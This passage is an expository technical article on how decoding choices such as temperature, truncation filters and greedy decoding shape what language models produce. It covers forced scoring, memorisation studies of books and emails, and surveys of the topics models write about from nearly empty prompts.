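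| 0.7 | 1,430 to 1 | 0.35% | 17,200 texts |
| 0.6 | 4,800 to 1 | 0.1% | 57,600 texts |
| 0.5 | 26,100 to 1 | 0.02% | 314,000 texts |

La Rosa puts the usual default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, but notes that Mistral suggests 0.15 in its model cards. At that setting, the rare item would appear on average once in about six quadrillion texts.

Lowering the temperature makes items even rarer when they depend on more than one unlikely choice. Suppose a fact appears only if the model picks a 1% option at each of two steps, and the only alternative at each step has a probability of 99%. Ancestral sampling produces the fact once in 10,000 texts on average. At T = 0.5, the probability of each 1% option falls to about one in 9,800, so the fact appears about once in 96 million texts.

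### Temperature zero

As T approaches zero, the odds in favour of the most likely token grow without limit, and sampling turns into always choosing that token. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the subject, describes this limit. Software can't divide by zero, so it treats T = 0 as an instruction to take the most likely token at every step. This is greedy decoding, which gives the same result as top-k sampling with k = 1. No other token can then be chosen, whereas a low temperature above zero only makes rare tokens less likely.

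Greedy decoding produces one text per prompt, so repeating a prompt 10,000 times adds no new items to an inventory. In practice, the outputs may differ slightly when the batch size changes. Khanbayov and Kurban found that logits moved by up to 0.94 when a model processed prompts in batches of 8 or 64 instead of one at a time, which is enough to change which of two closely matched tokens ranks first. This variation can add a few runner-up tokens to the outputs, but none from the tail.

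Greedy decoding can also miss text that the model often produces when sampled. Cooper and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama model a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differed from the book, although the book's exact wording had a 14% probability under top-k sampling with k = 40. Twenty samples would have had a 95% chance of including it.

Greedy decoding also doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose a model is writing a sentence about a symphony. It names Haydn with probability 0.4, and then always places the premiere in London. It names Mozart with probability 0.6, and then chooses Vienna or Prague with equal probability. The Haydn text has a probability of 0.4, and the two Mozart texts have 0.3 each. Greedy decoding starts with Mozart because 0.6 is more than 0.4, so it produces a text with a probability of only 0.3.

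### Temperature on tokens and temperature on texts

It would be natural to assume that sampling at T = 0.5 squares the probability of each whole text and rescales the results to sum to one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove it false. Decoders apply temperature to one token at a time and rescale at every step. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the resulting probability of a text x:

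Q(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …), where Z_t = Σ_v p(v | text so far)^(1/T)

Temperature on whole texts would divide every P(x)^(1/T) by the same constant. Here the divisor depends on the path through the text. It is smaller for texts that pass through steps where the model is unsure, which raises their probability. In the symphony example at T = 0.5, Z₁ is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 for all three texts. Z₂ is 1 after Haydn and 0.5 after Mozart, so the two methods rank the texts differently:

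| Text | Model's probability | T = 0.5 on tokens | T = 0.5 on whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haydn, London | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Mozart, Vienna | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Mozart, Prague | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, proves that the two distributions can be almost entirely disjoint even for texts of two tokens. The example above is a small case of its construction. Using a different temperature at each step does not solve the problem. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) describes two opening tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. One leads to texts with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the other to two texts with a probability of 0.25 each. Any token-level temperature leaves both openings at 50%, but applying T = 0.5 to whole texts gives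 the first 58% and the second 42%.

Token-level temperature is convenient for an inventory because, at a choice point, the odds rule applies to each name's total probability, however many texts express it. A token's probability already includes everything that could follow it. Mozart's share therefore rises from 60% to 69%. Temperature on whole texts instead lowers it from 60% to 53%, because a concept loses weight when its probability is spread over more texts. If a concept's total probability P is spread evenly over n texts, T = 0.5 gives it a weight of n × (P/n)², or P²/n. A composer about whom the model always writes the same sentence would therefore gain on one about whom it writes a hundred different ones.

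Sampling at a whole-text temperature requires slow approximate methods, such as repeatedly redrawing parts of a finished text. Researchers use these methods because they improve accuracy. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 36% of a set of mathematics problems at temperature one, 62% at a token-level temperature of 0.25, and 72% when the paper's method approximated a temperature of 0.25 on whole texts.

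### Correcting the counts afterwards

*When are likely answers right?* (2026) points out that low temperature leaves every text the model could write possible. In principle, a researcher can therefore sample at a low temperature and undo the distortion afterwards. The method is importance weighting, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as reweighting samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. If P(x) is the model's probability for a text and Q(x) the decoder's, each sampled text counts as w(x) texts:

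w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

To estimate how often texts have some property, the researcher adds up the weights of the samples that have it and divides by the number of samples. On average, this gives

Σ Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x), summed over texts with the property for which Q(x) > 0

The decoder's probabilities cancel, so the estimate is correct on average if Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) is, but any single run may still give a useless estimate.

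Suppose the prompt ends just before the composer's name, so that only the weight of one token matters. At T = 0.5, 10,000 texts contain about two mentions of lesser-known composers, compared with about 300 under ancestral sampling. Each of those two mentions has a weight of 157, and each mention of a famous composer has a weight of 0.97. The true share of lesser-known composers is 3%, but the weighted estimate is 1.6% in a run with one such mention, 4.7% in a run with three, and zero in the roughly one run in seven that has none. Weighting also cannot recover names that were never sampled, so two mentions give at most two of the sixty names.

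The problem gets worse when the item appears later in the text, because the weight then includes a factor for every token up to that point. Suppose the text contains a number of steps at which the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A common rule of thumb divides the number of samples by the average squared weight to estimate how many ancestral samples they are worth. For one such step, the average squared weight is 1.09 at T = 0.7 and 1.64 at T = 0.5, and these figures multiply across steps:

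| Number of 90/10 choices | Average squared weight, T = 0.7 | Average squared weight, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 141 |
| 40 | 27 | 390 million |
| 200 | 14 million | about 10^43 |

With 40 choices at T = 0.7, 10,000 weighted texts give about as precise an estimate as 370 ancestral ones. With 200 choices at T = 0.5, no feasible number of samples would be enough, because the decoder almost never produces the kind of text that the researcher wants to count. Ancestral texts contain the less likely option twenty times on average, but only about one text in a trillion at T = 0.5 contains it that often.

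*Power-SMC* (2026) controls such weights by updating them at every token as it moves from token-level sampling to temperature on whole texts. Other methods cap each weight at a constant, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as accepting a small bias in return for bounded variance. In an inventory of rare items, however, the bias is large, because those items have the largest weights. With a cap of 10, the composer estimate would average 0.2% instead of 3%.

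A filter causes the opposite problem. The weight of a reachable text is the product of the shares of probability that the filter kept at each step. With the earlier filter, which keeps 97% at each of 200 steps, every sample has a weight of about 0.0023. These weights don't vary, but the formula covers only texts with Q(x) above zero, so the estimate for a deleted composer is zero however many samples the researcher draws. The average weight estimates the total probability of all reachable texts, so the researcher can use it to work out how much is missing, but not what the missing 99.8% contains.

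The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own samples. *Stale but Stable* (2026) warns that nucleus sampling can break the condition the weights depend on. Its experiments avoid this by sampling at temperature 1 with all filters off.

### When temperature and filters are both on

Lowering the temperature before nucleus sampling concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, so fewer tokens are needed to reach the threshold. For the fantasy story that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps four words at T = 1, only "was" and "lasted" at T = 0.7, and only "was" at T = 0.5.

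For min-p, the odds rule gives the effect exactly. A token survives if its probability after temperature is at least b times that of the most likely token, which is the same as this condition on the original probabilities:

p(v) ≥ b^T × p_max

At T = 0.5, a min-p setting of 0.05 removes the same tokens as a setting of 0.22 does at T = 1. For T = 0.7, the equivalent setting at T = 1 is 0.12. Temperature doesn't change which tokens top-k or top-nσ keeps, and *Min-k Sampling* proves that this is also true of its own filter.

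If the filter comes first, it works on the model's original probabilities, and temperature only redistributes probability among the remaining tokens. According to Roush and colleagues, the widely used programs Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it last. In the composer example, with a temperature of 0.7, nucleus sampling at 0.99 and no other filter, filtering first keeps forty of the sixty lesser-known names, each of which appears about once in 17,200 texts. Applying temperature first raises the combined probability of the twelve famous names to 99.65%, so the filter removes all sixty lesser-known ones.

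As with the choice of filter, accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the difference between applying temperature before truncation and after it. La Rosa tested both orders with nucleus sampling and min-p on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The order changed accuracy by at most four percentage points. At temperature 1.0, any difference must be chance, because dividing the logits by one leaves them unchanged.

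## Whether a known word or passage can still be produced

If Louise Farrenc's name appears in none of 10,000 sampled texts, the decoder may have removed it entirely or only made it rare, and drawing more samples is a slow way to find out which. A researcher who already has a particular word or passage in mind can find out without sampling by using forced scoring, usually called teacher forcing in machine-learning papers. The researcher feeds the known text to the model and reads off the probability and rank of each token given everything before it.

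### Scoring a text under any decoder

Generating a text takes one run of the model per token, but with a finished text, a single run gives the next-token distributions at every position. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, note that this takes less time than generating a text of the same length. The researcher applies the decoder's rules to each distribution, looks up the token that the text actually has there, and multiplies the results. For a text s that follows a context x, a filter at temperature one gives

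P_filter(s | x) = P(s | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …) if every token survives, and 0 otherwise

where Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the total probabilities that the filter keeps at each step.

Suppose a phrase has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Ancestral sampling produces it 10.8% of the time. Top-k 40 raises this to 12.4% if the forty tokens it keeps hold 0.99, 0.90 and 0.98 of the probability at the three steps. But it can never produce a phrase in which any token ranks 41st or lower. Greedy decoding can't produce the example phrase if another token is likelier than the one with a probability of 0.2, as is the case in most contexts.

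The calculated probability is exact apart from rounding. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, checked this by scoring 250 Wikipedia passages and then generating 1,000 continuations for each. The passages appeared as often as the scores predicted. Temperature and filters act only on the model's output, so a researcher can reuse a single run to try fifty decoder settings with almost no extra computation.

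Forced scoring needs the model's complete next-token distributions, so it works on open-weight models but not on commercial ones that return only text or a few top scores. It also tests only the texts a researcher thinks to try, in the contexts the researcher supplies, so it works well for checking an existing inventory but poorly for building one.

### A test on 100 uncommon words

Awad and colleagues used forced scoring to measure how much ordinary vocabulary the usual decoder settings exclude. They drew 100 words at random from those ranked between 10,000 and 40,000 in frequency on the web, such as "crimson", "tyranny", "morphine" and "vulture", and checked them against a dictionary. They found ten uses of each word in books from before 1919 and gave the model the 256 tokens before each use. Another language model screened out incoherent extracts. This gave 1,000 word-context pairs.

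Awad and colleagues tested base models and their post-trained versions from seven families, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. A word is reachable in a context if all its tokens survive the filter, and the Word Coverage Score is the share of the 1,000 pairs in which the word is reachable. They also counted "erased" words, which were unreachable in all ten of their contexts. The table gives both figures under developers' recommended or default settings.

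| Model | Settings | Words unreachable in all ten contexts | Word-context pairs reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | nucleus 0.8, top-k 20, T = 0.7 | 43% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | nucleus 0.8, top-k 20, T = 0.7 | 48% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | nucleus 0.9, T = 0.7 | 31% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | nucleus 0.95, T = 0.7 | 37% | 16.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (base) | nucleus 0.95, top-k 64, T = 1 | 22% | 17.3% |
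| Gemma-4-E4B (post-trained) | nucleus 0.95, top-k 64, T = 1 | 57% | 5.9% |

For Llama and DeepSeek, the tested temperature closest to the recommended 0.6 was 0.7, so their defaults are slightly stricter than the setting tested. Each of these decoders prevented the model from writing the word the author had written in at least three-quarters of cases.

The count of erased words depends heavily on the choice of ten contexts per word. Suppose every word had the same 5.9% chance of being reachable in any given context. The share of words that failed in all ten would be 0.941^10, or 54%, which is close to the 57% for the post-trained Gemma model. With a hundred contexts per word, the share would be less than 1%, so most of those words are probably reachable in some context. For Llama, the same calculation predicts 7%, but the actual figure was 31%, so some words are much harder to reach than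 others with that model.

Rarity explains little of the difference in reachability between words. Across all models and settings, the correlation between a word's reachability and the logarithm of its frequency was only 0.29. "Supposedly" is one of the more common words on the list but was reachable in 7.6% of cases, compared with 50.1% for the rarer "bedside". Nearly all of the ten hardest words to reach that Awad and colleagues list are modifiers or verbs, such as "dubious", "saddened" and "exceptionally". Nine of the ten easiest are nouns, such as "horns", "offenders" and "volley". This is probably because a passage about cattle makes "horns" predictable, whereas "supposedly" is optional in almost any sentence. If so, an inventory of topics loses less than the average figures suggest, because topics depend mostly on nouns.

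The two Gemma-4-E4B models make the cleanest comparison in the table because they split words into the same tokens and ran with the same settings. The fall from 17.3% to 5.9% must therefore come from post-training, which made the authors' words unlikely enough for the filter to remove. This fall is extreme. Averaged over all the matched pairs of models and all the settings, the score fell only from 29.0% to 27.7%, and in Gemma-3-12B it rose. Some of the gap may also arise because continuing an old novel in mid-sentence is an odd task for a chat assistant.

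### How far the word test carries over

The old books could bias the results either way. Their prose is unlike most of what a current model was trained on, which makes the authors' words harder to predict. But these books are free to copy and common in training data, and a model that has partly memorised a passage will predict its next word easily.

The test is also more lenient than free writing because the 256-token lead-in to each word is the author's own text. At the 8.8% deletion rate that Garcés Arias and colleagues found for nucleus sampling at 0.9, the filter would have removed about 22 of those tokens. Some words counted as reachable can therefore be reached only after a passage that the decoder could not have produced.

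Awad and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on the loss, because a word that survives the filter counts in full even if its probability is cut to a tenth. They are right that the score misses this suppression, but it also treats one author's word choice as the standard, which overstates the loss when a filter deletes "saddened" but leaves "grieved" or "troubled". None of the 100 words names a person or place, so the study doesn't directly measure how many facts the filters delete.

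In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Tiwari and Suh (2024) computed the exact probability of four-token names under several decoders. Each name came from a passage in one of two large training collections and followed 50 tokens of text. On average, the last token of a name was five to ten times as likely as the first. This fits the earlier evidence that a name's first token largely determines the rest, and it means a filter is most likely to delete a name at its first token.

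Their examples also show that low scores can have different causes. "Egglestone Abbey", a real ruin in the north of England, had a probability of zero under top-k sampling, and the model was more likely to continue "Egglestone" with "is". "Mariano Rahoy" also scored zero, but it is a misspelling in the training data, and the model spelled the Spanish prime minister's name correctly, as "Rajoy", 97% of the time. "Gimpo Airport" had only a 3.2% chance because the model nearly always wrote "Gimpo International", presumably as the start of the airport's full name. The filter removed a real place in the first case and an error in the second, while in the third the model could still express the fact in other words. Forced scoring gives a low number in all three cases, so someone still has to check what the model writes instead.

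### Memorised passages

Studies of memorised training text ask the same question about longer strings. In 2024, the standard test gave a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage, decoded greedily, and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched exactly. Hayes and colleagues objected that users rarely decode greedily and can ask more than once. They replaced the yes-or-no result with the passage's probability q under a given decoder, and used the waiting-time rule to turn it into a number of attempts. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n draws is at least c when

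n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − q)

One of their passages, scored with the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, had a q of 16.2% under top-k 40. Four draws give a better-than-even chance of seeing it, and fourteen give a 90% chance. Greedy decoding never produces it, because the 37th token of the continuation ranks second. It takes a different token there and never returns to the original text. Every other token in the continuation ranks first, given the original text before it.

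In some of the other passages that greedy decoding missed, the token where the output diverged from the original text changed a fact. According to a Wikipedia article, a Japanese handball player competed in the 1988 Olympics. The greedy continuation gives the year as 1984, while top-k sampling reproduces the article's text, including the correct year, 9.09% of the time. Greedy decoding also places a Polish village south-west of its neighbour instead of east of it, though the correct text has a probability of 9.74%. Someone who read only the greedy output could not tell that the model also assigned substantial probability to the correct version.

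Hayes and colleagues then scored 10,000 passages from Enron emails with a smaller Pythia model. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them. With top-k 40, the same share had an even chance of appearing after about 18 draws per passage, and a 99.9% chance after about 170. With unlimited draws, the share reproduced would rise to 9.04%. Tiwari and Suh tested other models and decoders and found that random sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 draws.

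The remaining passages, roughly 9,000 of the 10,000, had a probability of exactly zero under top-k 40. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 ruled out slightly fewer, and ancestral sampling ruled out none. The practical loss is far smaller than 9,000 passages, since most were ordinary emails that the model would almost never have produced word for word even without truncation. The figure does show how quickly small losses compound in real text.

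The choice of decoder can reverse a comparison between models. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but under top-k sampling, GPT-Neo reproduced more at every number of draws.

### Why a looser filter can make a passage rarer

Loosening a filter does not always help a known passage appear, as Hayes and colleagues show in an appendix. About 1.5% of the Enron passages had at least a 10% chance of appearing in a single draw with k = 2, a larger share than with greedy decoding, k = 40 or k = 80. After many draws, more passages appeared with the larger values of k. Nucleus sampling and temperature gave similar patterns.

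This follows from the formula for filters. As k increases, a passage's probability stays at zero until k reaches the rank of its lowest-ranked token. It then jumps to its maximum and declines towards the ancestral probability, because each additional token the filter admits leaves less probability for the tokens in the passage. A passage whose lowest-ranked token ranks second is most likely at k = 2, and raising k to 80 makes it less likely. The same change raises the probability of a passage whose lowest-ranked token ranks 60th from zero to a positive value.

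Temperature has no such threshold, but whether lowering it makes a passage more or less likely also depends on the passage. If every token ranks first, lowering the temperature always makes the passage more likely, until it is certain at T = 0. If one token ranks second, the passage may become more likely at first, but its probability eventually falls to zero as T approaches 0.

Two invented 50-token passages show how large these effects can be. In the first, every token has a probability of 0.95, and a single alternative at each step has the remaining 0.05. The second passage is the same except at one step, where the model chooses a name. At that step, 59 names have a probability of 0.016 each, the name used in the passage ranks 60th with 0.01, and 46 others have 0.001 each.

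| Decoder | Every token at 0.95 | One name ranked 60th |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| T = 0.7, no filter | 48% | 0.4% |
| Top-k 40 | 7.7% | impossible |
| Nucleus 0.9 | 100% | impossible |
| Nucleus 0.95 | 100% | 1.0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 100% | 1.0% |
| Greedy | 100% | impossible |

Ancestral sampling produces the first passage only 7.7% of the time, because 0.95^50 is 0.077. Greedy decoding always produces it, since a token with a probability of 0.95 ranks first. Nucleus sampling and min-p also always produce it here, because they remove the one alternative at every step. An inventory made with any of these last three decoders would list the passage after every copy of its opening and omit the other continuations, which make up 92% of ancestral samples.

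The second passage appears in about one in 1,200 texts without a filter and never appears with top-k 40. Nucleus sampling also eliminates it at 0.9, but makes it thirteen times as common at 0.95, because that setting barely keeps the name and removes competing tokens at the other 49 steps. Filters can therefore expose text that a model has memorized strongly while hiding text that it has memorized weakly, and a small change of setting can switch a passage between exposed and hidden. The share of training text that a model reproduces under a filter is a poor guide to how much it has learned.

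In their study of near-verbatim text, Cooper and colleagues prove a limit on how many unlikely tokens a likely passage can contain. A token that ranks R-th has a probability of at most 1/R, since every token above it is at least as likely. A 50-token passage that ancestral sampling produces with a probability of 0.1% or more can therefore have at most nine tokens that don't rank first, and at most two outside the top ten. By the same argument, it can have at most one outside the top 40, so when top-k sampling with k = 40 makes such a passage impossible to produce, a single token is responsible.

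### Whole books

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They slid a 100-token window along each book in steps of ten characters and computed the probability of the last 50 tokens given the first 50, under top-k sampling with k = 40. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, since a probability of 0.9 for every token gives only 0.5% for all 50.

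The average hid large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B passed the test on about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, and those with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel from the same collection, coverage stayed below 0.4% at every threshold.

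Coverage also depended on how much preceding text the model was given. Memorised passages covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of preceding text and nearly 80% with 800. A passage that scores low after a short excerpt may therefore be likely after a longer one. However, large parts of several other books stayed below the threshold at every length tested, as did a novel published after the model's training, apart from its copyright notice and some well-known quotations.

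### When the exact wording is too strict a test

A score for one exact string leaves out near copies, and a filter can delete the exact string because of a trivial detail. To measure how much this matters, Cooper and colleagues treated any continuation within five token changes of the original as a match. Even two substitutions in a 50-token passage allow more than a trillion variants, too many to score one by one, so they searched for the likeliest variants and added up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the true total.

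Greedy decoding exactly reproduced 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The figure rose to 1.42% when the count included every passage that top-k sampling (k = 40) had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing exactly, and to 2.57% when near copies also counted. Exact matching under greedy decoding, the standard test a few years ago, would therefore have found fewer than a quarter of the passages in the broadest count.

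The results for Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby* show the effect of the filter more directly. In 1,606 overlapping passages, the exact text fell below the 0.1% threshold but the near copies together exceeded it. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was outside the top 40. Many differences were as small as the spacing around a dash. In one case where a single space made the difference, the near copies had a combined probability of 77.7%, yet the exact-string test counted the passage as one the model could not produce.

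The gap between texts and concepts that affects inventories also appears here, on a smaller scale. Allowing five token changes covers differences in spelling and punctuation but not a full paraphrase, so even the wider count is a lower bound on how often a model can convey what a passage says. The wider count can also include versions that change the meaning. The wrong Olympic year in the handball article altered only five of the 50 tokens, so the incorrect version would count as a near copy.

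### Memorised text that no one could sample

The 0.1% threshold was a cautious guess, and setting it properly requires knowing how much probability a model assigns to text it was not trained on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared each set of training passages with similar passages from after the training cutoff. For short strings, the comparison casts doubt on much of the apparent memorisation. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages in its training data. For articles written later, the rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high, and memory cannot explain those matches. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

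For long strings, the comparison has the opposite effect. The researchers paired books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors, removed quotations of older material from the newer books, and set the threshold at the highest probability of any remaining 50-token passage. The threshold was between 10^−27 and 10^−21, depending on the pair. Any passage above it is more probable than every passage tested from comparable unseen prose.

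By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book is in passages with a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 draws, given the right opening. Counting near copies raises that to 18.7%. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 would need about 3 × 10^21 draws to have the same chance of appearing, which at a thousand draws per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

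Cooper and colleagues set the threshold using one newer book per author, and they present it as a measured maximum with no guaranteed error rate. The result doesn't depend on the threshold's exact value, however, because passages at least 100,000 times as likely as the threshold still cover 55.6% of the book. The same procedure found almost nothing in another of the training books, a thriller called *Killer Instinct*, so it doesn't register every book as memorised.

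These scores also used top-k 40, but removing the filter would not make the missing passages likely enough to sample. A passage that survives the filter is no more likely without it. Ancestral sampling would give the deleted passages a positive probability, but for most of them it would be far too small for the passage to appear in any sample. Forced scoring could still measure that probability in a single run.

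## Surveys of what models write when given almost no prompt

Forced scoring only works on text that a researcher already has, so finding out which subjects a model writes about when the prompt doesn't name one requires sampling. Kwon and Zou sampled on a large scale, with a nucleus filter at 0.9. The filter probably had little effect on their figures for common topics but may have changed those for rare topics a lot.

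### How the survey worked

The survey used 36 openings, six in each of six styles: conversational phrases ("Actually,"), invitations to reason ("Let's think step by step."), wishes ("I want to learn about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), phrases in the style of an academic paper ("This study analyzes") and strings of only punctuation. For each text, the model received one opening at random and continued it until it produced the end-of-text symbol or reached 4,096 tokens.

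All sixteen models were post-trained. A chat model normally receives a user's words inside a template, a fixed set of markers showing who is speaking. Kwon and Zou left the template out because with it the models often replied to an opening like "Let's think step by step." by asking what the user wanted to think about. They also had fourteen models write fifty answers each to "Write a metaphor about time." With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. Removing the template recovers some of the range that the assistant format hides, though it does not turn a post-trained model back into a base model.

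The researchers cut each text off where it began to repeat itself. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the surveyed models, wrote free-form labels for the texts. About 3.8% of the texts got no usable label.

| Family | Models | Texts drawn | Programming and mathematics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 32,000 | 51.7% | under 0.05% |
| Qwen | 7 | 112,000 | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 32,000 | 19.9% | 4.6% |
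| Llama | 5 | 80,000 | under 19.9% | 1.9% |

Llama's most common category was literature, at 9.1%, and it also wrote a lot about psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen produced a large cluster of multiple-choice exam questions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 27.6% of Llama's. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated GPT-OSS's texts as more advanced, but by a smaller margin.

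### Differences in common topics

Kwon and Zou repeated parts of the analysis with other labelling models, another method of mapping the texts by meaning, and different halves of the set of openings. They did not vary the temperature or the nucleus threshold, so the filter's effect on their results can only be estimated.

For common topics there is a useful limit. At each step, nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes at most 10% of the probability, so rescaling multiplies what remains by at most 1/0.9. If the filter removes something at n steps, then

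share with the filter ≤ share without it × (1/0.9)^n

Programming and mathematics make up 51.7% of GPT-OSS's texts, 2.28 times Qwen's 22.7%. For the filter alone to produce this difference, it would have to act over at least eight steps. At nearly all of those steps, it would have to remove close to the full 10%, and almost everything it removed would have to lead away from programming and mathematics. A text of several hundred tokens has more than eight steps, so the limit does not rule this out, but it would be an unlikely coincidence.

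The similarity of models within a family also suggests that the large differences are real. Kwon and Zou compared the topic distributions of every pair of models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The two GPT-OSS models scored 0.94, although one has six times as many parameters as the other. If GPT-OSS's tendency to write about technical topics came from which tokens happened to fall just below the threshold, two models of such different sizes would probably not have such similar topic distributions. The Llama models also resembled one another, as did the Qwen models, though the two DeepSeek models were less similar.

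The choice of openings is probably a bigger problem for these percentages than the filter. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational openings, invitations to reason and bare punctuation, while academic openings led more often to medicine and biology. A survey with more academic openings would have reported different shares. Kwon and Zou's test of splitting the openings into halves does not address this, because each half contained the same mix of styles. The 51.7% is therefore best read as a result for these 36 openings.

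Findings that something is present also remain valid when the output is filtered. One Llama text contained links to a person's Facebook and Instagram accounts, and both links worked when the researchers checked them in January 2026. Any text that a filtered decoder produces is also possible under ancestral sampling, so the model can write those links without the filter too. A developer who runs the same survey as a privacy audit and finds no personal details learns much less than one who finds some, because the filter may have removed them.

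### Missing topics

Suppose a single token determines the topic of a text. Three topics have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10%, and fifty others have 0.1% each. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 reaches its threshold at the third topic and removes the other fifty, which raises the shares of the remaining three to 63.2%, 26.3% and 10.5%. A bar chart of the most common topics would look about right, but a list of all the topics sampled would have three entries instead of 53.

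A large sample makes this error harder to notice. It takes about 3/q texts drawn by ancestral sampling to have a 95% chance of seeing a topic of probability q, so if a topic is missing from 16,000 such texts, a researcher can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.02%. Each of the fifty deleted topics has five times that probability.

The threshold can also turn a small difference between models into a large one. Suppose one model gives programming 50%, literature 31%, history 10% and religion 9%, and another gives them 50%, 28%, 11% and 11%. The first model's top three topics total 91%, so the filter deletes religion. The second model's total only 89%, so religion stays. The models differ by two percentage points on religion, but a table of the results would show 0% for the first and 11% for the second.

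Real texts rarely settle on a topic in one step, so the loss is smaller. The word after "Actually," is likely to be something like "I" or "the", which leaves almost every topic open. Suppose a topic emerges over five steps, each with four equally likely options. Each of the 1,024 possible topics then has a probability of 0.25^5, or about 0.1%, the same as each deleted topic above. But the filter deletes none of them, because three options reach only 75%, so it keeps all four at every step. A topic that some texts reach gradually and others reach through one unlikely word would become rarer but not disappear.

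The survey contains many rare topics. A topic needed only 50 texts, about 0.02% of the total, to count as one of the 123 main categories, and roughly 3,400 texts fell into smaller categories. So the filter did not reduce the inventory to a handful of subjects, as it does in the one-step example, but nobody can tell from these data how many more rare topics would have appeared without it.

Truncation may remove the most when the prompt is nearly empty. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Prompting the Unknown* that, for an idealised model, answers become less varied as the prompt contains more information about the task. A prompt like "Well," contains almost none, so the model has many possible continuations. The next-token distribution is flat at the start of such a text, and the tokens chosen there do the most to determine its subject.

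This matters most for the narrower subcategories. Kwon and Zou report many zeros in their table of programming and mathematics subcategories, and take them as evidence that each model family specialises. In literature, they found little or no fantasy, science fiction or romance from GPT-OSS, and little or no "creative writing" from DeepSeek. A filter that favours the most likely continuation could easily produce such patterns within a single category, even if the models' underlying preferences were much milder.

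Some of the zeros may also come from the labels. The labelling model invented its own subcategories, and the programming table has separate entries for "algorithm design" and "algorithmic problem solving", so a family can score zero on one because its texts were labelled as the other. "Creative writing" similarly overlaps with "short story" and "fantasy". Even for the broad categories, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on only 75% of a sample of 32,768 texts, and all three labelling models agreed on 63%. They disagreed most often over related fields, such as medicine and biology. Such errors hardly matter for a category with thousands of texts, but GPT-OSS's share for religion amounts to fewer than 16 texts, so a few labels could change it a lot. At DeepSeek's rate there would have been about 1,470, and labelling errors and the filter probably don't explain the whole gap. It therefore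 seems safe to conclude that GPT-OSS is much less likely than DeepSeek to write about religion, but not that it almost never does.

### Topic frequency and competence

A topic's share of these texts is also a poor measure of what a model can do when someone asks about that topic. GPT-OSS wrote fewer than 64 texts about law out of 32,000, but Kwon and Zou argue that a legal question would steer it towards legal text, unlike a prompt such as "Actually,". Context also makes truncation less likely to remove legal terms, because words such as "lease" and "damages" are among the most likely continuations after a sentence about a tenant suing a landlord.

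The argument is convincing, but the paper gives little evidence for it. It reports no legal test scores, and the benchmark it cites dates from 2023, before GPT-OSS existed. Still, it would be strange if a model's competence in a topic depended on how often it brings up that topic. It would then know little about anything it doesn't bring up, and few people would assume this about a colleague.

### One greedy text from an empty prompt

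Another way to look for traces of the training data takes much less computation: give the model only the marker that opens a new document, decode greedily, and read the single text it produces. In 2023, four of OpenAI's models, two for general text and two for code, produced nearly the same Java file this way, while older models in the series produced something else. In 2024, the base version of Llama 3 8B produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question followed by its answer.

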